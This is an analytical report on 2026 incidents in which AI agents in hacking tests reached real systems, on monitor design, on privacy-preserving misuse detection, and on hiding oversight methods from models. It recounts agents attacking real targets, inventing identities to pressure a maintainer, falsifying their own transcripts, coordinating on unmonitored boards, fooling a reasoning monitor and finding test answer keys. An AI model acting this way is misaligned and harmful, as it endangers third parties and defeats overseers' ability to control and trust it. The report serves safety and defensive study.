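| Share read | Transcripts to read, out of 141,006 | Chance of including at least one bad run | Chance of including the Mythos 5 run | Chance of including all three July incidents |
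|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 1% | less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 42,302 | 88% | 30% | 7% |

Reviewers would have to read about 39% of the transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Finding one might be enough, since it would probably lead to a full search, as happened in July. But an organisation that samples 30% and treats what it finds as the whole problem will usually miss at least one incident. The figures in the last column are low because two of the three incidents happened in a single run each.

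The independence assumption means that choosing one transcript does not change the chance of choosing another. This assumption fails if reviewers select whole tests and read every run of each. The four Opus 4.7 runs were attempts at the same test, so there would be only three separate chances of finding a bad run. The chances of including at least one would fall to 3%, 27% and 66%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the chance that a 10% sample leads to a discovery falls from 47% to 26%. Random sampling can also find only transcripts that are in the pool. Including the January run would raise the chances slightly, to 7%, 52% and 92%, but Anthropic's first search left out the set it belonged to.

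The April runs went unnoticed for about three months and the January run for about seven. Even if a sample had happened to include one of them, it would have come too late to help the victims.

### Tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in the same month, though the isolation of its test environment did not fail. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also deliberately left internet access on, because agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

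In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs as out of scope.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

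Nobody had built a monitor for this test. The behaviour began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's security team, using its general monitoring, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI could evidently stop an agent quickly once it knew of a problem, so a purpose-built monitor might have prevented most of the three-day delay. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

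One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs cooperated on a far larger scale. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved and was not monitoring, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

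A range needs a monitor that can compare runs, because a transcript read alone may look like one agent's odd behaviour. It also needs a record that agents can't change. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the OpenAI agents found ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. If agents can do that, even reading every transcript doesn't guarantee that reviewers will see what happened.

### Preparing a test under the new rules

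At the end of August, Anthropic published a procedure for hacking tests. The company follows this procedure and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to it too. AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident.

The range should have no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own interface, whose keys stay outside the range. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. Such a check would have caught the misconfiguration behind all four Anthropic incidents if it covered every machine. In at least one incident, the open path ran through the machines the model was supposed to attack, so checking only from the model's starting machine might have missed it.

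Sealing a test range off from the internet makes the test less realistic, because real attackers look things up and download tools. If the testers already intended to seal the range, verifying that it is sealed doesn't reduce realism any further. AISI's test would have passed any configuration check, since its internet access was on by design. The institute now expects testers to justify internet access, and is building finer controls over which connections a range permits. Anthropic still allows for tests that need the internet, but first wants to establish with the evaluator that they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

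Next, the model under test should try to break the sandbox before the real evaluation. It first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one, so that a model that escapes the first still can't reach the internet. This step is meant to catch failures like OpenAI's, in which models used a flaw that nobody knew about. It would probably also have revealed Irregular's open connection, unless the second sandbox had the same misconfiguration.

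The rehearsal takes time but doesn't affect the realism of the test that follows. It can't prove that the sandbox is secure. If a model fails to escape in 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes. Anthropic therefore advises partners who plan hundreds or thousands of runs to rehearse at length.

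Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't reach a goal as intended tend to look for other ways. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. But some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

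The two Claude models that lost their targets during the run needed a way to give up, since a check at the start would not have helped them. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The January model had already tried to stop, so a working abort command might have prevented that incident.

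Requiring that tasks be solvable reduces realism more than the other requirements do. To confirm that a task has a solution, someone normally has to know one, which rules out some of the hardest and most informative problems. With a real target, an attacker doesn't know in advance whether a way in exists. An easy way to quit may also lead a model to give up on a task it could have solved, and its score would then understate its ability.

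### Stating the scope as instructions

Every prompt should specify which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. Anthropic recommends writing these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". Such a claim can be false, as it was in the Claude incidents, where it gave the models a reason to explain away evidence that the systems they had reached were real. None of the prompts in these incidents specified which systems were in scope.

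Opus 4.7 might have behaved much better with clear limits. In replays of the unmodified run, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firm note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that it was real and assumed it was part of the exercise.

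Instructions may become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope shortly before Mythos 5 took harmful actions and measured how often the model stopped.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Replays of the AISI case also suggest what Anthropic calls a momentum effect. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the share of replays in which the model began the attack fell from 83% to 13% when its notes included a warning that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers showed it explicit evidence that the developers were real.

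Limits in the opening prompt are therefore useful, but they may be weakest late in a long run, when an agent that is stuck is most likely to look outside them. Repeating them throughout the run could help, but it would make the exercise look more artificial, and the tester would learn little about how the model behaves without constant reminders. This hardly matters in a test of hacking skill, since professional security testers also work within an agreed scope, but it could spoil a test of whether the model would overstep its limits unprompted.

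### Monitoring a test while it runs

Anthropic's procedure requires continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor is given the scope of the exercise, and it ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes outside that scope. The monitor must be able to end the run because Mythos 5 rarely stopped by itself.

A scope monitor only has to detect hacking aimed at the wrong target, so it can let other hacking continue. The ordinary classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident run, including many before the model had reached the internet, because they detect hacking of any kind. A scope monitor barely reduces a test's realism as long as false alarms are rare, although each false alarm ends a run that might have produced a valid result.

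Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. None of these monitors had been running during the incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code's auto mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Retrospective monitor that reads the reasoning, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

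The result in the first row doesn't show how well the live monitor would detect a different kind of failure, because Anthropic built the monitor in response to these incidents. The auto mode classifier probably did badly on the research model because it is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and the run looked like an ordinary exercise.

The retrospective monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more worrying. The monitor classified the actions as harmless because the model's reasoning emphatically described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a similar warning from AISI that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look benign to a monitor.

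Withholding the agent's reasoning from the monitor in every case would not solve the problem. In the research model's run, the monitor needed the reasoning because the actions alone gave little sign that anyone had been harmed. A designer could run two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, and stop the run if either raises an alarm. This would produce more false alarms, but a persuasive argument in the agent's reasoning could no longer keep both monitors from raising one.

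Researchers can also interrupt the model and ask whether its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic tried this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the rate was close to zero. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that no operator would read the answer (27% versus 13%). Such questions might be useful early in a run, but a later denial is very little evidence that real systems are unaffected.

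Network monitoring doesn't depend on the model's explanations. In a range that should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a reason to stop the test. This rule would have ended the Claude runs when they first reached the internet. It would have been useless at AISI, where outside connections were normal and a monitor would have had to distinguish downloading a tool from contacting a stranger. Testers who leave the internet on for realism therefore need a much better monitor than those who seal the range.

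The last requirement is to alert a person, because an automatic stop ends only one run. A person can recognise that the same fault affects hundreds of others, halt them all and warn the victims. AISI's staff did this within hours of their first alert. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

This doesn't make the tests less realistic, but it does require staff. Runs last a day or more, so someone must be available at night and at weekends (the behaviour at AISI began on July 25, a Saturday). Too many alarms would also cause the same fatigue that made Claude Code's users approve dangerous commands. If one run in a thousand set off a false alarm, a programme of 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed, would produce about 141. People could investigate that many carefully, but not the roughly 14,100 they would get if the rate were one in ten.

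### Reports since October 2026

The outside review of the four Claude incidents appears to be unfinished. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agreed by early September to investigate them for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR staff may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

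On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers worked from the report alone, before the new access began, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, so the review is not an independent check on what happened in the test ranges. METR does not appear to have published findings on the Claude incidents or on AISI's by late October. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

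AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident on October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 therefore seems unusually prone to this behaviour, but AISI found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks of the same kind in simulated tests.

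In Anthropic's September experiments, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going out of scope. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower. The newer models also took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Still, these rates are too high to rely on the model's restraint if the isolation fails.

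Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In its October analysis, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent a model from causing harm even if it behaves unexpectedly.

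## Protecting customers' confidential data while detecting misuse

In a test range, a developer decides what to record, and most of the secrets are its own. But a bank, hospital or law firm that sends work to a developer's model is responsible for other people's secrets. Many of these customers want zero data retention.

Their reasons are partly administrative. Customers told Anthropic that every company holding their data is another vendor they have to trust. A bank has to tell its own clients about a new vendor, change its contracts, and make sure the vendor stores and audits the data as the bank's rules require. Other rules limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a firm can't easily clear a reviewer at an AI company to read it.

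Hospitals also depend on patients being willing to talk. Zach Powers, head of security at the health-care AI company Abridge, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) that protecting sensitive data is fundamental to earning clinicians' and patients' trust.

A stored copy can also outlast its purpose. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page about its most capable models, states that the company keeps prompts past the normal deletion date if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. Willing reports that storing proprietary data with the provider violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. That is probably too broad, because the regulation lets companies contract outside firms to process personal data. A firm's promises to its clients may still rule out such storage.

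According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company makes an exception to zero data retention for images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps these images so that people can review and report them as the law requires.

### Misuse that single requests don't reveal

Under zero data retention, a provider can still check each request as it arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that these checks miss some of the most serious misuse, because the harmful intent is visible only when someone compares several requests.

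Imagine that a thief wants to steal customer records and sends a model five requests over two weeks:

1. Explain what a company's public web pages usually reveal about the software it runs.
2. Summarise the published security flaws in a particular file-transfer program.
3. Write a script that checks whether a server runs an old version of that program.
4. Change the script so that it works through a list of addresses.
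5. Write a program that compresses a large folder and uploads it in pieces.

A system administrator could have an honest reason for any one of these, but together they look like a plan to find vulnerable companies, break into their systems and take their data.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the combination is more informative. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each suspicious request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent clues, then after *k* of them

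odds that the account belongs to an attacker = 2^*k* / 9,999.

After one request, the probability is about 0.02%, too low to justify blocking the user. After five it is 0.3%, and after twelve it is 29%. Real clues are correlated, since an honest administrator who asks the first question is more likely to ask the others, so the probability would rise more slowly than in this example. But software that keeps no record of earlier requests can't add up the clues at all.

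Attackers already spread their work across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, drawn from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Stolen credentials are also a problem for the customer. A thief with a company's access key can send requests that each look ordinary. Detecting a sudden change in how the key is used requires knowing how the company's staff normally use it. OpenAI adds the case of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, which a check of only the latest request could easily miss.

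None of this determines how long a provider should store the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but hasn't shown that the period has to be 30 days.

If a simple alarm goes off when it finds *n* related requests within *W* days, an attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by spacing requests *W*/(*n* − 1) days apart. An attack that needs *k* requests then takes (*k* − 1)*W*/(*n* − 1) days. With twelve requests and an alarm at five, the attack takes about 19 days under a 7-day window and about 83 under a 30-day window. Longer retention allows a longer window, which slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop the attack, and 30 days is not a special threshold. The delay may still be useful because it gives the victim more time to repair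 the flaw that the attacker is relying on.

### The dispute over retention in 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic, the two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, which let the company offer it more widely. Anthropic required prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days for both models.

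According to Anthropic, the retention requirement for new models applied only to organisations that used Claude under zero-data-retention agreements, including those that bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Those agreements still covered older models, so customers could keep zero retention by not using the new ones.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes an Anthropic report predicting that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers complained on social media. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and Willing reports that financial institutions, health-care providers and legal firms could not adopt them.

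On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests while keeping zero data retention. In the announcement, OpenAI criticised retention requirements in "some recent frontier-model deployments" without naming a company. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) identified the company as Anthropic. On paper, at least, OpenAI competed by promising more monitoring than before with the same privacy.

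Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. The customer would store the records, and Anthropic's software would search them for misuse. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

This temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with the June rule. Anthropic had said storage was necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse, but it exempted some customers for nearly three months before the replacement opened. In November it extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Live classifiers and Anthropic's usage policy still apply, and the company can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it. Anthropic also chooses who is eligible and limits the offer mainly to customers' own internal applications, which probably keeps out most deliberate attackers. But a thief can still steal a well-vetted bank's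 access key, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for storing data.

### What customers could use by December

Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. It is unclear how many customers have it.

A second OpenAI system, Private Inference, is at an earlier stage. It hides prompts and answers from OpenAI, even while the model processes them, using hardware that blocks the machine's operator from accessing them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the system on September 29 and announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25.

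Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has been in public beta since November 23. Eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's developer platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. The September announcement also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but neither was listed when the beta began. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that submitting the form does not guarantee access.

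Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) also reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent. Customers could easily overlook this limit. A law firm's contract would be protected if sent in a prompt, but might not be if uploaded as a file. Long agent sessions also give a model the most opportunity to act beyond its instructions.

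The June rule still applies to customers who have neither system nor the temporary exemption. Anthropic also applied it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### How the records are stored and searched

The table compares the two systems as their developers and press reports describe them. The last row covers only questions the companies left unanswered when they announced the systems, because OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September.

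| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in a planned option |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer | The customer, for content that OpenAI stores |
| What searches it? | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider operates on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
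| Who investigates a flag? | The customer's security team | The customer, from its own records |
| What does the developer learn? | That there is an alert, with metadata but no content | The category and severity of the alert |
| What did the announcement leave open? | The length of the search window and the effect of withdrawing a key | The storage period and the handling of false alarms |

Anthropic's system stores encrypted safety records in space the customer provides. These records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning. The provider holds temporary copies during the transfer and then deletes them, so "zero retention" begins shortly after the answer. Metz reports that customers must still keep the records for 30 days.

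OpenAI's system also works on records that the customer stores. In August, OpenAI was developing an option to store the content on its own computers, encrypted with the customer's keys. This would suit customers who don't want to run the storage themselves, but OpenAI would hold a copy, even if its staff couldn't read it.

Detecting misuse across requests requires keeping a record somewhere, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A customer whose rules forbid a second copy of its data, even in its own cloud, therefore can't use this kind of detection.

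Customers who hold their own encryption keys can monitor and cut off access to their records, but detection software still has to decrypt the records to search them. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer can replace its key, audit its use and remove Anthropic's access. According to Anthropic, each operation it performs with the key also appears in the customer's audit log at its cloud provider. The customer could therefore see an unexpected burst of decryption, though the log wouldn't show what the software did with the text. With attestation, the customer could learn which program had read the text, but not whether the program's judgements were sound.

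Letting customers withdraw a key could also defeat the monitoring if they can keep using the model afterwards, since they could then switch off the search whenever they like. Designers should prevent this, for example by suspending access to the model when the search fails.

The search is a retrospective review of the stored data. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. These scans are better suited to operations that last days or weeks, so the customer still depends on the live classifiers to stop a fast attack.

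On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. Fewer companies therefore have access to the content, but Anthropic has to rely on another company to run its detection properly. Customers of these two services also need to read the cloud provider's terms, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* refers them to the provider's own documents on retention.

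Storing each customer's records separately may weaken the misuse detection that justified keeping them. In June, Anthropic wanted to compare activity across accounts, which is straightforward with a central store. If the records are in hundreds of separate cloud accounts, a scan of one customer's records may not be able to include another's. If the attacker in the earlier example sends the twelve requests through keys stolen from four companies, three through each, the probability of an attack based on any one company's records falls from 29% to about 0.08%. Anthropic could compare alerts from different customers, but three requests would be unlikely to produce an alert. Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can connect activity across customers, which is probably the most important gap in what they disclosed.

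### Who investigates an alert

When Anthropic's software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers, so a company can feed it into its ordinary security software without spreading confidential text. The customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

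The review may be harder than it sounds because, according to Exame, the safety records are stored in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. If the team has to look up the numbers in the company's other logs, a customer that has switched those logs off for privacy couldn't investigate the alerts it receives. A customer should test this before relying on the system, ideally by triggering a harmless alert and tracing it back to the original conversation.

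According to Help Net Security, a regulated firm is now responsible for staffing its own alert queue. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and expects storage costs to be small, so for many customers the main expense will probably be reviewers' time. In the earlier example, if the alarm went off at twelve suspicious requests, about 71 of every 100 alarms would be false, and a reviewer would have to read all 100 cases to find the 29 or so real ones.

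An OpenAI customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer that disagrees can explain itself and may choose to share the relevant content.

This choice does little for some customers. If a law firm's work on a hacking case triggers an alert, the firm may be forbidden to show OpenAI the documents that would clear it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such designs. One possible solution is to have an independent reviewer read the transcript and tell the provider only whether the alert was justified.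 The reviewer would need to be someone with whom the customer may share confidential material, such as an outside lawyer bound by the same confidentiality.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief has stolen a bank's access key, the bank wants to know. Its security team can check whether the employee who owns the key was at work that day, while a provider could only guess from the transcript. The customer is also well placed to deal with an employee who misuses the model on their own account.

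The arrangement is weaker when an agent has harmed someone outside the customer's company, because the customer may want to fix the problem quietly if admitting it could be expensive. It is weakest when the company's management is behind the misuse, because the managers then learn from the alert that their misuse has been detected.

The alert sent to the developer is the main protection in such a case. Anthropic's September announcement emphasised that flags go directly to the customer, but Metz's account of the November beta shows that Anthropic is alerted too, without the related content. Anthropic should be suspicious of a customer that receives serious alerts every week and always reports that they were harmless, even if nobody at Anthropic can read the content.

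The developer then has to act on a probability. Let *q* be the probability that an alert reflects real misuse, *F* the cost of suspending an innocent customer and *H* the harm from letting a guilty one continue. Suspension is the cheaper choice if

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If a wrongful suspension costs $1 million and an attack costs $10 million, the developer should suspend whenever *q* is above about 9%. At a *q* of 29%, it would suspend the customer and be wrong in 71% of such cases. Someone who could read the transcript could usually settle the matter first. Without human review, the developer therefore either suspends more innocent customers or tolerates more guilty ones.

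Vetting customers in advance improves these figures because it lowers the share of customers who are attackers. It is less useful for companies that resell access, because a software company may pass every check and still have a customer who wants to use the model for fraud. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to extend the temporary zero-retention option to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Those terms should specify who investigates an alert about a reseller's customer and whether the reseller must identify that customer to Anthropic.

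### The case for each arrangement

Having the developer store customers' data is the best way to catch dishonest customers and attacks that run through many accounts, because the developer can search everything in one place and suspects can't tamper with the evidence. But it also creates a large collection of confidential data that attracts intruders and that the developer's own staff could misuse. For customers whose data are not especially sensitive, the security benefit may well outweigh these risks.

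Enterprise Frontier Safeguards makes most sense for a large regulated company that already has cloud storage and a security team. The company keeps custody of its data and its own cleared staff handle the alerts, while Anthropic provides the detection. Wells Fargo's head of security said this split was exactly what the bank had asked for, but he is not neutral, because the bank helped design the system. The big companies that advised Anthropic also don't represent smaller customers.

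The argument for Private Safety Processing is that the developer can act on very little information. A category and a severity level are enough to start an inquiry, and OpenAI doesn't have to ask for the content, though the customer may offer it. The planned storage option would also open the system to companies that can't run their own. Combined with Private Inference, it could eventually protect the content during and after processing, but misuse detection would then have to run inside the sealed hardware too.

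In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Since September, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. The companies' designs now differ less than what each has explained about them, and a buyer can learn more from precise questions than from the product names. Willing suggests asking whether metadata, logs and safety signals are covered as well as prompts and answers, and which countries' authorities could access the computers that hold them.

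No independent measurement has shown which system detects more misuse. The companies could start by planting attacks split into parts in test accounts, some confined to one customer and some spread across several, and publishing how many their software found under each storage arrangement. The results would also show whether 30 days is a sensible period.

### Access for cyber defenders

Security teams that protect hospitals, banks and power grids want the models that are best at hacking, because they need to find weaknesses before attackers do. Developers restrict these models because of that hacking ability. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which the company announced in April to use Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills for defense. The payments company FIS has tested Anthropic's models against its own systems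 through the project. The later Mythos models are also available only to approved partners.

Defenders often have an even better reason for secrecy than a bank does. An attacker could use a list of flaws that a power company hasn't repaired yet, and a security firm may have promised its clients not to share such findings with anyone. But misuse monitors look for the same kind of work. In the earlier arithmetic, each suspicious request doubled the odds of an attack because honest users seldom make such requests. Professional testers, however, make them routinely. If a tester is just as likely as an attacker to make each request, the odds don't change however many requests the software compares.

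A monitor for defenders therefore needs information other than the subject of the request. The most useful is probably the list of systems the team has permission to test, which would let a scope monitor work as it does in a cyber evaluation. The customer can keep the list on its own side of the boundary and tell the developer only that an agent has left its scope. The monitor would have to check the actual network address, since an agent may be wrong about which company it is attacking.

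Anthropic's strongest models have come with stricter conditions than this group might like. The 30-day rule applies to every Mythos model from Mythos 5 onwards, and the public offer of temporary zero retention lists only the Fable models. Partners can ask Anthropic about other privacy controls, so some may have private terms. According to Metz, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also covers Mythos, so an approved partner that qualifies for the beta should now be able to keep the records in its own cloud.

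A partner can also limit how much of its work is subject to the retention rule. Under Anthropic's policy, zero data retention is unavailable in any workspace where one of these models is accessible, so a security firm could set up a separate workspace for the strong model and do its other work with older models elsewhere, under its existing agreement.

Stolen credentials are especially dangerous here because an approved defender's key gives a thief a model with fewer restrictions, and the thief's requests look like the defender's usual work. A developer could reasonably require individual accounts for each approved user, keys that work only from known machines, and access that expires when a project ends. These checks don't require access to the content of the work, so even a defender with strict confidentiality duties could accept them.

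Small hospitals and water companies need protection as much as a large bank does, but few have staff who could review alerts at night or judge whether an agent's behaviour was legitimate. If they were given the strongest model and left to monitor it themselves, in practice nobody would be watching. They may be better off with a tool that finds and repairs flaws but can't carry out attacks, or with a vetted security firm that tests their systems for them. The firm would learn their weaknesses, but they would be trusting one specialist under contract instead of running a dangerous model themselves.

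## Keeping oversight methods hidden from the AI being overseen

Just as banks and cyber defenders want to keep secrets from AI developers, developers should keep some secrets from their own models. A model that knows which questions a safety test contains, or what sets off a monitor, may be able to appear safe when it isn't. In this case, the surveillance-free zone keeps the overseers' work hidden from the AI.

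A model can learn how people monitor it by reading about their methods, either in files, messages and code that it opens while working or in documents that later become training data. It can also learn without reading about them if its training rewards depend on what a monitor detects, because training gradually favours behaviour that isn't penalised. Restricting access to documents therefore solves only part of the problem.

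Some evidence already suggests that what a model knows about its oversight affects its behaviour. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when Anthropic's researchers told it that no operator would read the answer. In a study of whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI found that their reasoning was generally easy to monitor. But it warned that if agents learn to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it, tests could overestimate how safe the agents are.

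### What an agent can read

Anthropic staff discussed a working attack prompt in a Slack thread that some internal agents could read, and Anthropic later added a canary string to the thread. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text whose only purpose is to reveal copying. If it appears in an agent's output or logs, staff know that the agent has read the thread.

A canary string gives a warning only after an agent has read the text, and it may miss an agent that uses the information without repeating the string. Developers can also search training data for the string and remove every document that contains it, but a paraphrase without the string would get through. The agents could have read a thread about a monitor's weaknesses as easily as the thread about the attack.

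Agents may also find information that nobody posted for them. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's git history, the record of earlier versions of its files, for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and started decrypting the answer key. Encrypting the answers therefore helps little if an agent can get the decryption key. Agents also carry more and more notes from one session to the next. Anthropic worries that an attacker could plant instructions in these notes, and a note about how a test works would also remain available in later sessions.

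Published research can reach a model through its training data. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts this as one legitimate reason for withholding some findings. It cites the researcher Alex Turner's idea of "self-fulfilling misalignment", that a model trained on many claims that AI systems behave a certain way becomes more likely to behave that way. Turner suggests filtering such material from training data, which would let people keep publishing for each other. However, a filter will miss some documents, and a model trained on less safety research is less useful to safety researchers.

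### Private tests and separate audit teams

Developers should hide the particular test scenarios and the exact instructions given to the monitor from the AI being overseen. Hiding everything about oversight would be impractical and mostly pointless, since a recent model's training data probably already describes how developers monitor chains of thought and set traps in tests. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret.

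A private test set is a collection of test items that the developer doesn't publish or use in training. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of situations it doesn't recognise, but recognises a fraction *k* of the test items and always behaves well on those. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = *r*(1 − *k*).

If *r* is 5% and *k* is 60%, the test shows a rate of 2%. A developer can look for this effect by comparing results on similar public and private items, but needs about 590 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 5% and 2%. Somebody has to write all the private items, and researchers elsewhere can't reuse them or point out their mistakes.

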